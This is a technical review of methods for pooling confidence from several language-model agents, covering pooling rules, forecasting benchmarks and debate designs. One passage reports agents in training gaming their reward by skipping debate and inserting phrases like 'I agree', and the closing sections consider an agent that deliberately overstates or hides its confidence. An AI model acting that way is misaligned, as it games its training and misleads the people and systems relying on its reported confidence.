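There are two standard ways to average. Linear pooling averages the probabilities $p_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to one:

$$\bar p=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i$$

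Logarithmic pooling averages the log odds instead. Extremising moves the result away from one half by multiplying the log odds by a factor $d$ greater than one. With equal weights, the two steps together are

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

When $d$ is one, this is plain logarithmic pooling. When $d$ equals the number of agents, it is Bayes' rule for independent evidence and even prior odds. The table shows the resulting probability of the first option:

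| Rule | Agents agree (80%, 70%) | Agents disagree (80%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Linear pooling | 75% | 55% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 75% | 57% |
| Logarithmic pooling, extremised with $d=\sqrt3$ | 87% | 61% |
| Bayes' rule | 90% | 63% |

The maximum is too high when the agents disagree, because it leaves out the second agent's confidence. When they agree, the average is too low, because the second agent's weaker support pulls it down instead of raising it. All five rules select the first option here. But if a third agent also favours the second option with 70% confidence, the maximum-confidence rule still outputs the first option at 80%, while Bayes' rule gives that option only 42% and selects the second.

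The Bayesian figures are right only if the evidence is independent. If the second agent had read only part of what the first read, its opinion would add nothing, and 80% would be right in both cases. If ten runs of one model each gave 70%, Bayes' rule would combine them into 99.98%, although all ten may rest on the same evidence.

Logarithmic pooling also gives extreme reports more influence. If two agents report 40% and a third reports 99.9%, linear pooling gives 60% and logarithmic pooling gives 88%. An agent that reports 100% fixes the result at 100% unless another reports 0%. One overconfident agent can therefore dominate the pool almost as easily as it wins under the maximum-confidence rule, unless the system first caps or recalibrates the agents' reports.

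### Why averages are underconfident

Averaging calibrated forecasts that differ from one another produces an uncalibrated forecast. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), Hora first showed this in 2004, and Ranjan and Gneiting later showed that such averages tend to be underconfident.

For an event with two outcomes, the reason takes only a few lines. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $D$ be the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean $\bar p$. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so

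$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\bar p)=\sum_i w_i\operatorname{Var}(p_i)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)+D$$

A straight line fitted to the outcomes against $\bar p$ therefore has a slope of $1+D/\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)$. A calibrated forecast would have a slope of one, but this slope is steeper whenever the agents differ, so the real probabilities vary more than the average forecast does. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a similar result for a wider class of forecasts, in which the underconfidence equals twice the expected disagreement.

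An example from Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, shows how large the effect can be. Two calibrated experts forecast rain over a period with three equal parts:

| Part | First expert | Second expert | Average | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Middle | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Last | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

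The second expert says 67% only in the first part, so it must rain on 67% of those days. The first expert says 33% in both the first and middle parts, so rain must average 33% over the two, which means it never rains in the middle part. The average forecast is 17 points higher in the other parts than in the middle, while the frequency of rain is 67 points higher, a slope of four. Bayes' rule for independent evidence would be only slightly more accurate, giving 24% in the middle part and 56% in the others. Here the two experts' calibration is enough to work out the right probabilities, but Guo and colleagues note that many different probabilities usually fit the same calibrated forecasts.

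One remedy is to stretch the average. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the beta-transformed linear pool, which for a yes-or-no event is

$$\hat p=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big)$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one leaves the average unchanged. Setting both to two turns 75% into 84% and 55% into 57%.

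### When extremising makes things worse

The slope formula shows that the average is too close to the event's overall frequency, or base rate, which need not be one half. If the base rate is $\pi$, Bayes' rule for independent evidence becomes

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Suppose an event has a base rate of 20% and two agents with independent evidence each say 30%. Both have found some reason to think the event more likely than usual, and together their evidence justifies 42%. Extremising their average away from 50% with $d=\sqrt3$ moves it in the wrong direction, from 30% to 19%.

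Shared evidence also weakens the case for extremising. If two calibrated agents say 80% because they have read the same article, 80% is correct, but the correction still raises it to 92%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on human forecasters in which the right amount of extremising depends on how diverse their information is. Copies of one model make many of the same errors, so they probably justify less extremising than the same number of different models.

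If the agents are overconfident, their average may not need extremising. Their forecasts are too far from the base rate, and averaging moves them back towards it wherever the agents differ. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites evidence from Hora that linear pooling can then be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. Whether to extremise an average therefore depends on whether the agents' overconfidence is larger than the underconfidence that averaging adds.

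### Tests on forecasting systems

Researchers have tested these rules on forecasts of real events. They often run such tests after the outcomes are known, and limit the agents' searches to news from before each forecast date. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which several agents search the news independently and each give a probability. They estimated that about 1.7% of its search results still gave away later information, but leaving out the suspect responses barely changed its Brier score. They also tested ways of combining ten such forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real events. Lower Brier scores are better:

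| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, drawn at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervising agent picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervising agent reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervising agent searches again to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, with log odds multiplied by $\sqrt3$ | 0.1076 |

The supervisor that picked one forecast did no better than choosing one at random. The supervisor that could write its own forecast did worse than the mean, and it tended to give outlying opinions too much weight in its reasoning. The supervisor that could search did slightly better than the mean, but it had new evidence, and the system kept the mean unless the supervisor was highly confident in its change.

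The fixed correction by $\sqrt3$, a value from earlier theoretical work, gave the largest improvement. It turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%. Alur and colleagues found that language models tended to hedge towards one half, sometimes saying 60% when 85% was warranted. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. If a forecast is on the wrong side of one half, the correction makes it worse.

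Yuan, Alur and colleagues got the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, published in November 2026. They applied the same correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A difference in method may partly explain the conflicting results. The earlier test corrected the mean of ten forecasts, while this one corrected single forecasts, which contain random error that averaging would partly remove and extremising magnifies. The model and the questions also differed. The mean of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts scored 0.1417, but the test doesn't show whether the correction would have improved it.

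Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy more by giving the combining model the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained a small Qwen3.6 model to revise forecasts after reading the probabilities and reasoning for a group of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by 1% or by 5%. This lowered the Brier score to 0.1375, although the difference from the ten-forecast mean could be due to chance. Without the reasoning, the trained model scored a worse 0.1476.

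### Which models to combine

How much an average helps depends on how much its members differ. For $n$ forecasts of an event with outcome $y$,

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their mean squared distance from the average. Adding a less accurate model can therefore improve the average more than adding a more accurate one, if its forecasts differ enough from the others.

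*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested all 101 possible teams of five forecasts from five models, with at most three forecasts from each model, on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. The best team used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best remaining team scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. Luck probably also helped the best team, since it was chosen from 101 teams using only 113 questions, so its exact make-up matters less than which models were hard to replace.

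Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, took the best forecaster in each group as the target, and tested 1,121 pairs of weaker ones. One version of linear pooling learned its weights from half of the questions, and these weights did not have to add up to one:

| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best forecaster | Pairs that did so |
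|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% |
| Logarithmic pooling, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% |

The group figures overstate how well pooling works, because they count the best of many pairs on the test questions. The share of all pairs that succeeded better indicates what a developer could expect from a pair chosen in advance. Using three to five models instead of two barely helped, and learned linear pooling succeeded in 11 or 12 groups each time.

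Learned weights can also favour models that saw the answers in training over models that forecast well. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that a logistic regression and a small neural network combined models' forecasts better than the classical rules did. But some models had trained on data from after the events. The apparent gap between frontier and small models was 35.8% overall, but only 8.9% on questions whose answers no model could have seen.

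### Making different models' confidences comparable

80% confidence from one model may not mean the same as 80% from another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that some models inflate their confidence in their own answers far more than others do. Token probabilities have the further problem that they depend on an answer's length and on how common its words are.

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, first convert each model's confidence to a common scale, using a curve fitted to that model's own graded answers:

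$$\tilde c=\sigma\big(a\ln c-b\ln(1-c)+k\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability, and $a$, $b$ and $k$ are fitted. Two agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning once and answer again. For each agent, the main method keeps the second answer only if the log odds of the agent's confidence have risen by more than a learned threshold, and otherwise keeps the first.

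The method then combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, it adds the log odds of their confidences. If they disagree, it outputs the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log odds from that answer's. This is Bayes' rule from the worked example, which gives 90% when the answers agree and 63% when they disagree. For two agents, the method picks the same answer as a maximum-confidence rule applied to the recalibrated confidences, but it reports a different confidence.

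Adding log odds assumes that the agents have independent evidence, but agents that have read each other's reasoning don't. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log odds by a discount $w$. The value that best fitted the graded answers was below one in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In the worked example, that discount lowers 90% to 81% and 63% to 59%. For two agents, multiplying the summed log odds by 0.65 is the same as extremising their average by a factor of 1.3, so even agents that had read each other's reasoning warranted more confidence than a plain average gives. With token probabilities, the discount reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.100 to 0.055 without changing any answers.

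They tested 30 pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The table shows the change in F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with the better agent working alone, using stated confidence:

| Benchmark | Debate | More confident answer after debate | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −4.8 | −5.3 | +0.5 |
| VAST (judging a text's stance) | −6.0 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
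| EZStance (judging a text's stance) | −8.2 | −7.3 | −0.9 |
| HatEval (detecting hate speech) | −3.3 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | +4.4 | +4.4 | +3.4 |

Choosing the more confident answer after debate did about as badly as debate, so most of the loss on the first four benchmarks came from the debate. Fusion avoided that loss because it could go back to an agent's first answer.

Fusion's clearer benefit was in discrimination, as its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than that of a single agent or of either form of debate tested. Much of this benefit seems to come from combining the agents rather than from debate. Fusing the two first answers without debate was only 0.1 points worse on the ranking measure when using token probabilities, and 0.5 points worse when using stated confidence. But even with the discount, fusion's confidence was usually less well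 calibrated (it had a higher ECE) than that of debate, which reported one agent's recalibrated confidence unchanged.

### Taking the lower estimate

If every agent is overconfident, multiplying their odds makes the combined estimate even more overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Other agents running the same model estimated the chance of success, one before the attempt and one after reading the proposed solution. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but its estimates averaged about 70% before and 73% after. Multiplying the odds for estimates of 70% and 73%, as if they were independent evidence, would give 86%.

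Taking the lower of the two estimates worked better:

| Estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| After the attempt | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Average of the two | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The lower estimate had a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for the review after the attempt and 0.35 for the estimate before it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the error from 0.37 to 0.31. For Gemini 3 Pro, which was nearly always sure of success, it made almost no difference (0.66 to 0.65).

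Taking the minimum lowers confidence whether or not the lower estimate is better informed, so it helps when agents are overconfident and would hurt if they were underconfident. The minimum didn't separate successes from failures any better. The higher estimate had the worst calibration but the best discrimination for GPT and Claude, though with so few successes these differences are uncertain. Calibration is easier to repair afterwards than discrimination. For GPT, recalibrating the estimates made after the attempt cut their error to 0.01. A developer with graded results might therefore do better to keep the estimate that ranks tasks best and recalibrate it.

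### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these rules helps much when most agents confidently share a misconception. In the surprisingly popular method, which Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 78% of people answer Koriat's question about the capital of Australia with Sydney and 22% with Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who say Canberra know that Sydney is a common mistake, and expect 80% to choose it. The average prediction is then 88% for Sydney and 12% for Canberra. Canberra gets 22%, more than predicted, so the method chooses it. This works because only the people who know the right answer can foresee the mistake.

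Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the method to language models, but did not ask the models for predictions. They estimated them from how often the models' answers coincide over many questions. With $N$ agents giving answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the score of an answer $s$ is its number of votes minus the number expected:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=s]-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a_j)$$

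They prove that if the agents err independently and do at least as well as chance, the right answer's average lead is no larger under this score than under a majority vote. They suggest that language models have fewer systematic biases than crowds of people, so the method has less to correct.

How they estimated the predictions may matter more. An estimate averaged over many questions can't reflect that a particular question is misleading. If the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, the expected votes for an answer rise with its actual votes, so the method always chooses the majority's answer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where each model predicts the others' answers to the specific question being asked, which might expose a shared misconception.

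Ai and colleagues had more success with a reversed version of the score and with votes weighted by accuracy. An agent that is right with probability $x$ on questions with $K$ options gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

When there are two options, one agent that is right 90% of the time outvotes five that are right 60% of the time, but not six. If the agents err independently, no rule that uses only their answers and accuracies does better. Both methods beat majority vote in tests that included general-knowledge questions and preferences between answers, even when the researchers estimated accuracies from how the models agreed rather than from graded answers.

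### What each rule needs

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | Confidences on a common scale | Agents disagree, or one is always too sure |
| Linear pooling | Nothing beyond the confidences | Agents agree on separate evidence, or share a bias |
| Bayes' rule | Calibrated agents, independent evidence and the base rate | Agents share evidence or are overconfident |
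| Extremised average | A factor suited to the agents | Forecasts are already too extreme, or the base rate is far from one half |
| Learned weights or discounts | Graded answers to similar questions | The models or the questions change |
| Lower of two estimates | Agents known to be overconfident | Agents are underconfident |
| Surprisingly popular | Each agent's prediction of the others' answers | Informed agents can't foresee the common mistake |

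Graded answers help most when they come from the same kind of question. Alur and colleagues also fitted the correction factor instead of fixing it at $\sqrt3$. Fitting it on the same benchmark gave a Brier score of 0.1071, slightly better than the fixed factor's 0.1076. Fitting it on an older set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, so a developer with only the older data would have done better to keep $\sqrt3$.

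## Can debate be redesigned so that confidence follows correctness?

Pooling rules depend on the confidences agents report, and debate can make those confidences less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Several research groups have therefore changed the debate itself, partly because an ordinary round of debate among copies of one model leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged.

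A thorough test of such a design would compare it with a majority vote that uses as much computation, since a vote can also improve with more samples. It would measure the calibration of the final answers as well as their accuracy, and include an agent that overstates its confidence. None of the studies described here did all three.

### Starting with more varied answers

Copies of one model often give the same first answer, which leaves them little to debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a small 2024 model (Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B) write ten answers to each question. They then picked five to start the debate, one at a time, and whenever possible chose an answer that differed from those already picked.

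This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Part of the increase comes from drawing ten answers instead of five. Making the sampling more random did not help. Qwen then tended to give the same answer in a different style, or in Chinese or Korean.

The procedure also discards evidence. Suppose seven of the ten samples give one answer, two give a second and one gives a third. Each answer gets at least one of the five places, so the first answer's lead shrinks from 7–2 to 3–1 or 2–2, depending on which repeats fill the other two. The agents can no longer see how strongly the samples favoured the first answer, even if they favoured it because it was right.

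On average across six benchmarks, debate that started from varied answers beat a majority vote over five samples by less than a percentage point for Qwen and by about one point for Llama. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored about two points lower than the vote for both models. The debate used about 30 answers per question, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a vote over that many.

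### Debating only doubtful answers

Another approach is to hold fewer debates. In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), a single agent answers the question, argues against its own answer, and then gives a final answer with its confidence in both lines of reasoning. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question. A small neural network combines these with the agent's confidence into a score between 0 and 1, and the system holds a debate if the score is below 0.7.

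According to the technical report, *iMAD* (2025), one debater then defends the first answer while another looks for faults in it. A judge ends the debate when one side is clearly better, or after five rounds. The table shows accuracy with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets:

| Benchmark | One answer | Vote over five answers | Debate on every question | iMAD |
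|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6% (653) | 77.3% (3,482) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8% (764) | 88.2% (3,772) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% (618) | 74.5% (3,622) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) |
| OKVQA (images and general knowledge) | 88.3% (1,945) | 89.2% (11,031) | 89.8% (7,803) | 90.3% (2,601) |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% (2,245) | 77.6% (14,013) | 81.0% (8,796) | 81.3% (3,489) |
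| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.0% (1,720) | 86.2% (9,833) | 89.4% (6,777) | 90.8% (2,893) |

iMAD beat the vote on all six benchmarks with 24% to 37% of the tokens, which none of the other designs here has been shown to do. But the vote may have been unusually weak. By default, Fan and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of zero, which makes its output almost the same every time. If they did this for the vote too, its five answers would mostly have been copies of one another, and the vote did improve on a single answer by as little as 0.1 points.

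iMAD can beat debate on every question because debate also spoils right answers. On GSM8K, debating everything corrected the first answer on 19.1% of questions and spoiled it on 14.0%. iMAD debated only 22% of the questions, but these included most of the ones that debate corrected (16.2%) and few of the ones it spoiled (2.7%).

Confidence alone was a poor guide to when to debate. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often had high confidence. DOWN, a rival method that starts a debate when the first agent's confidence is below 0.8, was 0.9 to 12.2 points less accurate than iMAD. Fan and colleagues used the threshold that DOWN's developers recommended, so a better threshold might narrow the gap.

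iMAD itself remains open to agents that sound too sure. On MMLU, it skipped the debate on about half of the questions where debate would have corrected an error. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to these short factual questions often sounded fluent and confident, which gave the network few signs of doubt. They did not test an agent that deliberately hides its doubts. They also trained the network's score to be calibrated, but that score only decides whether to debate, and they report no calibration for the final answers.

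### Showing agents one another's confidence

During a debate, the system can attach a confidence score to each answer. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) computes the score from token probabilities and adds it to the agents' prompts. DebUnc, a method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, can also reduce the receiving model's attention to an uncertain message.

The most detailed test is in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025). Its system, ConfMAD, pairs GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The agents answer separately, then speak in turn for two rounds. They are instructed to pay special attention to the confidence scores. If they still disagree, ConfMAD applies a maximum-confidence rule and outputs the more confident agent's answer.

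The confidence is either a number from 0 to 100 that the agent states, or the probability of the $n$ tokens in its answer, raised to the power $1/n$ so that long answers don't automatically score lower. Lin and Hooi calibrated these scores using separate questions from the same benchmark. Platt scaling turns a raw score $s$ into

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

with $A$ and $B$ fitted to graded answers. Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. Temperature scaling, which works only for token probabilities, makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme before the system computes the score.

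The table averages their results over both pairs of models and four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The second column covers first-round disagreements in which one agent was right and the two scores differed:

| Confidence shown | Right agent was surer | Final accuracy | Final ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | – |
| Token probability, uncalibrated | 60% | 74.4% | 0.27 |
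| Token probability, Platt scaling | 67% | 76.0% | 0.03 |
| Token probability, histogram binning | 64% | 75.1% | 0.08 |
| Token probability, temperature scaling | 70% | 75.7% | 0.11 |
| Stated, uncalibrated | 51% | 75.1% | 0.23 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 68% | 76.3% | 0.10 |
| Stated, histogram binning | 56% | 74.1% | 0.23 |

Removing Platt scaling lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.6 points, but made the final confidence far less reliable. With stated confidence, the right agent was then surer only about half the time, about what chance would produce. Accuracy fell so little partly because the agents settled many of their disagreements by discussion, leaving fewer for the final rule to decide. With histogram binning, stated confidence was no better calibrated than with no correction. Lin and Hooi had fitted every correction to first-round answers, so the corrections may have suited later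 rounds less well.

Most of the improvement came from the discussion. With Platt-scaled stated confidence, the individual agents' final answers were 3.3 points more accurate on average than in a debate without confidence. Choosing the answer of the more confident of the two agents added less than a point. After one round of discussion, the correct agent was the more confident one in only 55% of the remaining disagreements, so confidence was a weak guide to which answer to choose.

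The agents did not always use the scores sensibly. In one published example, two agents called Bob and James discussed which crops farmers grew at Yangshao sites in ancient China. James had the right answer, and Bob adopted it, citing James's confidence of 92, although James's scores had been 85 and 84. James cited its own earlier score of 85 as further evidence for its answer.

ConfMAD produces six answers per question, but Lin and Hooi did not compare it with a vote over six answers. Their debate without confidence is also a weak baseline, because two agents who disagree can't form a majority, so the system picked between their answers at random. With three agents, showing confidence helped less.

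### Choosing which answers agents read

A system can also restrict which answers reach each agent. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) showed in a mathematical model that many similar responses can drown out the rest, and that agents tend to settle on a misconception that most of them share. Estornell and Liu proposed three ways to change the set of responses between rounds. Quality pruning keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question, and diversity pruning keeps those that differ most from one another. In the third, a model lists the errors in a response and rewrites it.

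The experiments used groups of six agents, with GPT-3.5 and three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 74% with ordinary debate and 79% with the changes combined. Diversity pruning alone lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 65% to 58%. Keeping unusual answers helps when the majority is wrong, but an answer can also be unusual because it is a mistake. On arithmetic, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 33% to about 49%, and rewriting alone accounted for all of that gain.

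Estornell and Liu neither compared their method with a vote nor measured confidence. Lin and Hooi applied it to their pairs of agents, where it averaged 70.8%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary debate. They suggest that so much pruning may not suit such small groups.

Giving a majority's responses less weight is gentler than removing some of them. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) proves, in a similar model, that if each of $m$ agreeing agents gets a weight $\alpha$ below one, they have the same effect as $\alpha m$ agents in an ordinary debate, so ten agents with a weight of one half would count as five. This helps only if the weights fall when the majority is wrong. If the weights come from the agents' confidence, a majority that is confident but wrong keeps its full influence.

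Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, set out to stop overconfident agents from dominating. Their system gives agent $i$ a weight for its influence on agent $j$:

$$W_{i\to j}=\frac{C_i\,R_i\,I_{ij}}{S_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is an estimate of the model's ability based on its size and training data, $R_i$ is its average confidence so far, $I_{ij}$ is how much its answers have differed from agent $j$'s, and $S_i$ is the number of possible exchanges it has missed. Agent $j$ reads only the agents whose weight is at least average. The system also lowers any first-round confidence above 80% to 80%, and any between 60% and 80% to 60%, so an agent gains nothing by reporting 100% instead of 80%. But the formula gives more weight to agents that others have already read often, so an early advantage can grow.

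With five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, CortexDebate averaged 69.4% over eight benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for a vote. The vote used one answer from each model, while the debate ran for up to five rounds and so used more computation. Sun and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing whom each agent reads. Choosing by self-rated confidence gave 62.1%, about the same as a restricted debate with no such rating (62.7%). Having agents rate one another gave 66.7%. They did not report calibration or add an agent that overstates its confidence.

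### Training agents to use confidence

Zhu and colleagues went further and trained agents both to state better confidence and to respond to it. In the first stage, an agent gives each answer a confidence from 0 to 10, which the system converts to a number $w$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is proportional to

$$z\ln w+(1-z)\ln(1-w)$$

This is a proper scoring rule. Training on randomly chosen questions worked poorly, because the models were usually right and nearly always reported a confidence of 10. Training on harder questions, which they answered correctly about half the time, worked better. On hard questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.15 and its AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75, with similar changes for Llama. Zhu and colleagues took these measurements before the debate and do not report calibration after it.

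In the second stage, the agents read their peers' answers and confidences, and training rewards them for right answers as well as for accurate confidence. To explain why this might help, Zhu and colleagues modify the Dirichlet model of debate, in which an agent adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer. In their version, it adds the peer's confidence instead. Belief in the right answer then tends to rise if

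$$\frac{E[wz]}{E[w]}\ge E[z]$$

and the inequality is sometimes strict. It says that right answers must carry at least as much confidence on average as wrong ones. An agent that always reports 95% meets the condition only with equality, so its confidence neither helps nor hurts. What matters is therefore discrimination, not calibration. (The proof treats the total confidence in a round as unrelated to how much of it supports the right answer, so the result is safest when every higher level of confidence means a higher chance of being right.)

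In the earlier example of five agents with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, the average belief in the right answer starts at 60%. If right answers come with 90% confidence and wrong ones with 60%, one round raises that belief to 64%. If the confidences are swapped, as they might be on Koriat's misleading questions, it falls to 56%.

The table shows average accuracy over the same six benchmarks as before. "Varied answers" are the five picked from ten:

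| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote over five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, trained with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate with confidence training but ordinary first answers | 75.5% | 70.9% |

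Debate with confidence training clearly outperformed ordinary debate, and the confidence reward itself added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. When Zhu and colleagues started both kinds of debate from the same first answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones. But a trained debate produces at least 25 answers per question, while the vote used only five, all from untrained models. The results don't show whether a larger vote among the trained models would do as well.

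During training, the agents learned to earn rewards without debating, by ignoring their peers' reasoning and confidence and outputting only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". This reward had a weight of 5, compared with 10 for a right answer and 3 for accurate confidence. However, an agent could earn it by inserting the phrases without weighing anyone's argument.

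A published example shows how far agents can depart from the mathematical model. Five agents were asked for the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon. Two answered "full" with confidence 3 out of 10 each, two answered "waning crescent" with 2 and 3, and one gave the correct answer, "third quarter", with 2. Adding up confidences would favour "full" with 6, against 5 for "waning crescent" and 2 for "third quarter". But one of the agents that had answered "full" switched to "third quarter", citing the reasoning of the agent that had chosen it, and raised its confidence from 3 to 8. It seems to have changed its answer because of the argument rather than the confidence score.

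### When one agent overstates its confidence

The theorem assumes that all the agents are equally accurate. Suppose four agents are right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence, while a fifth is right only half the time. If the fifth reports 50%, right answers receive 76% of the total confidence on average. If it reports 100%, they receive 73%, slightly less than the 74% they would get if every answer counted equally. A cap of 80%, like the one in CortexDebate, would restore the 74%. Weighted updates therefore limit the damage from one overconfident agent, whereas a maximum-confidence rule would always choose that agent.

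One of Lin and Hooi's pairings comes closest to a real test. On BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 alone was right 76.0% of the time and GPT-4o mini 62.8%. When uncalibrated token probabilities served as confidence scores, the correct agent was the more confident one in only 22% of first-round disagreements. Debate with these scores reached 69.4% accuracy, about the same as debate without them (69.3%). After Platt scaling was used to calibrate the scores, the correct agent was more confident in 82% of these disagreements. Debate accuracy rose to 74.7%, which was still below Phi-4 alone.

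Platt scaling could correct the models' scores because they were misleading in a consistent way and Lin and Hooi had graded answers from both models. It would not correct for an agent that began to overstate its confidence only after calibration. Elahi and colleagues, who combine agents' confidences after a debate, also rely on corrections fitted to each agent's past answers. None of these studies included an agent that exaggerates on purpose, so it is unknown how much influence such an agent would gain before it was detected.
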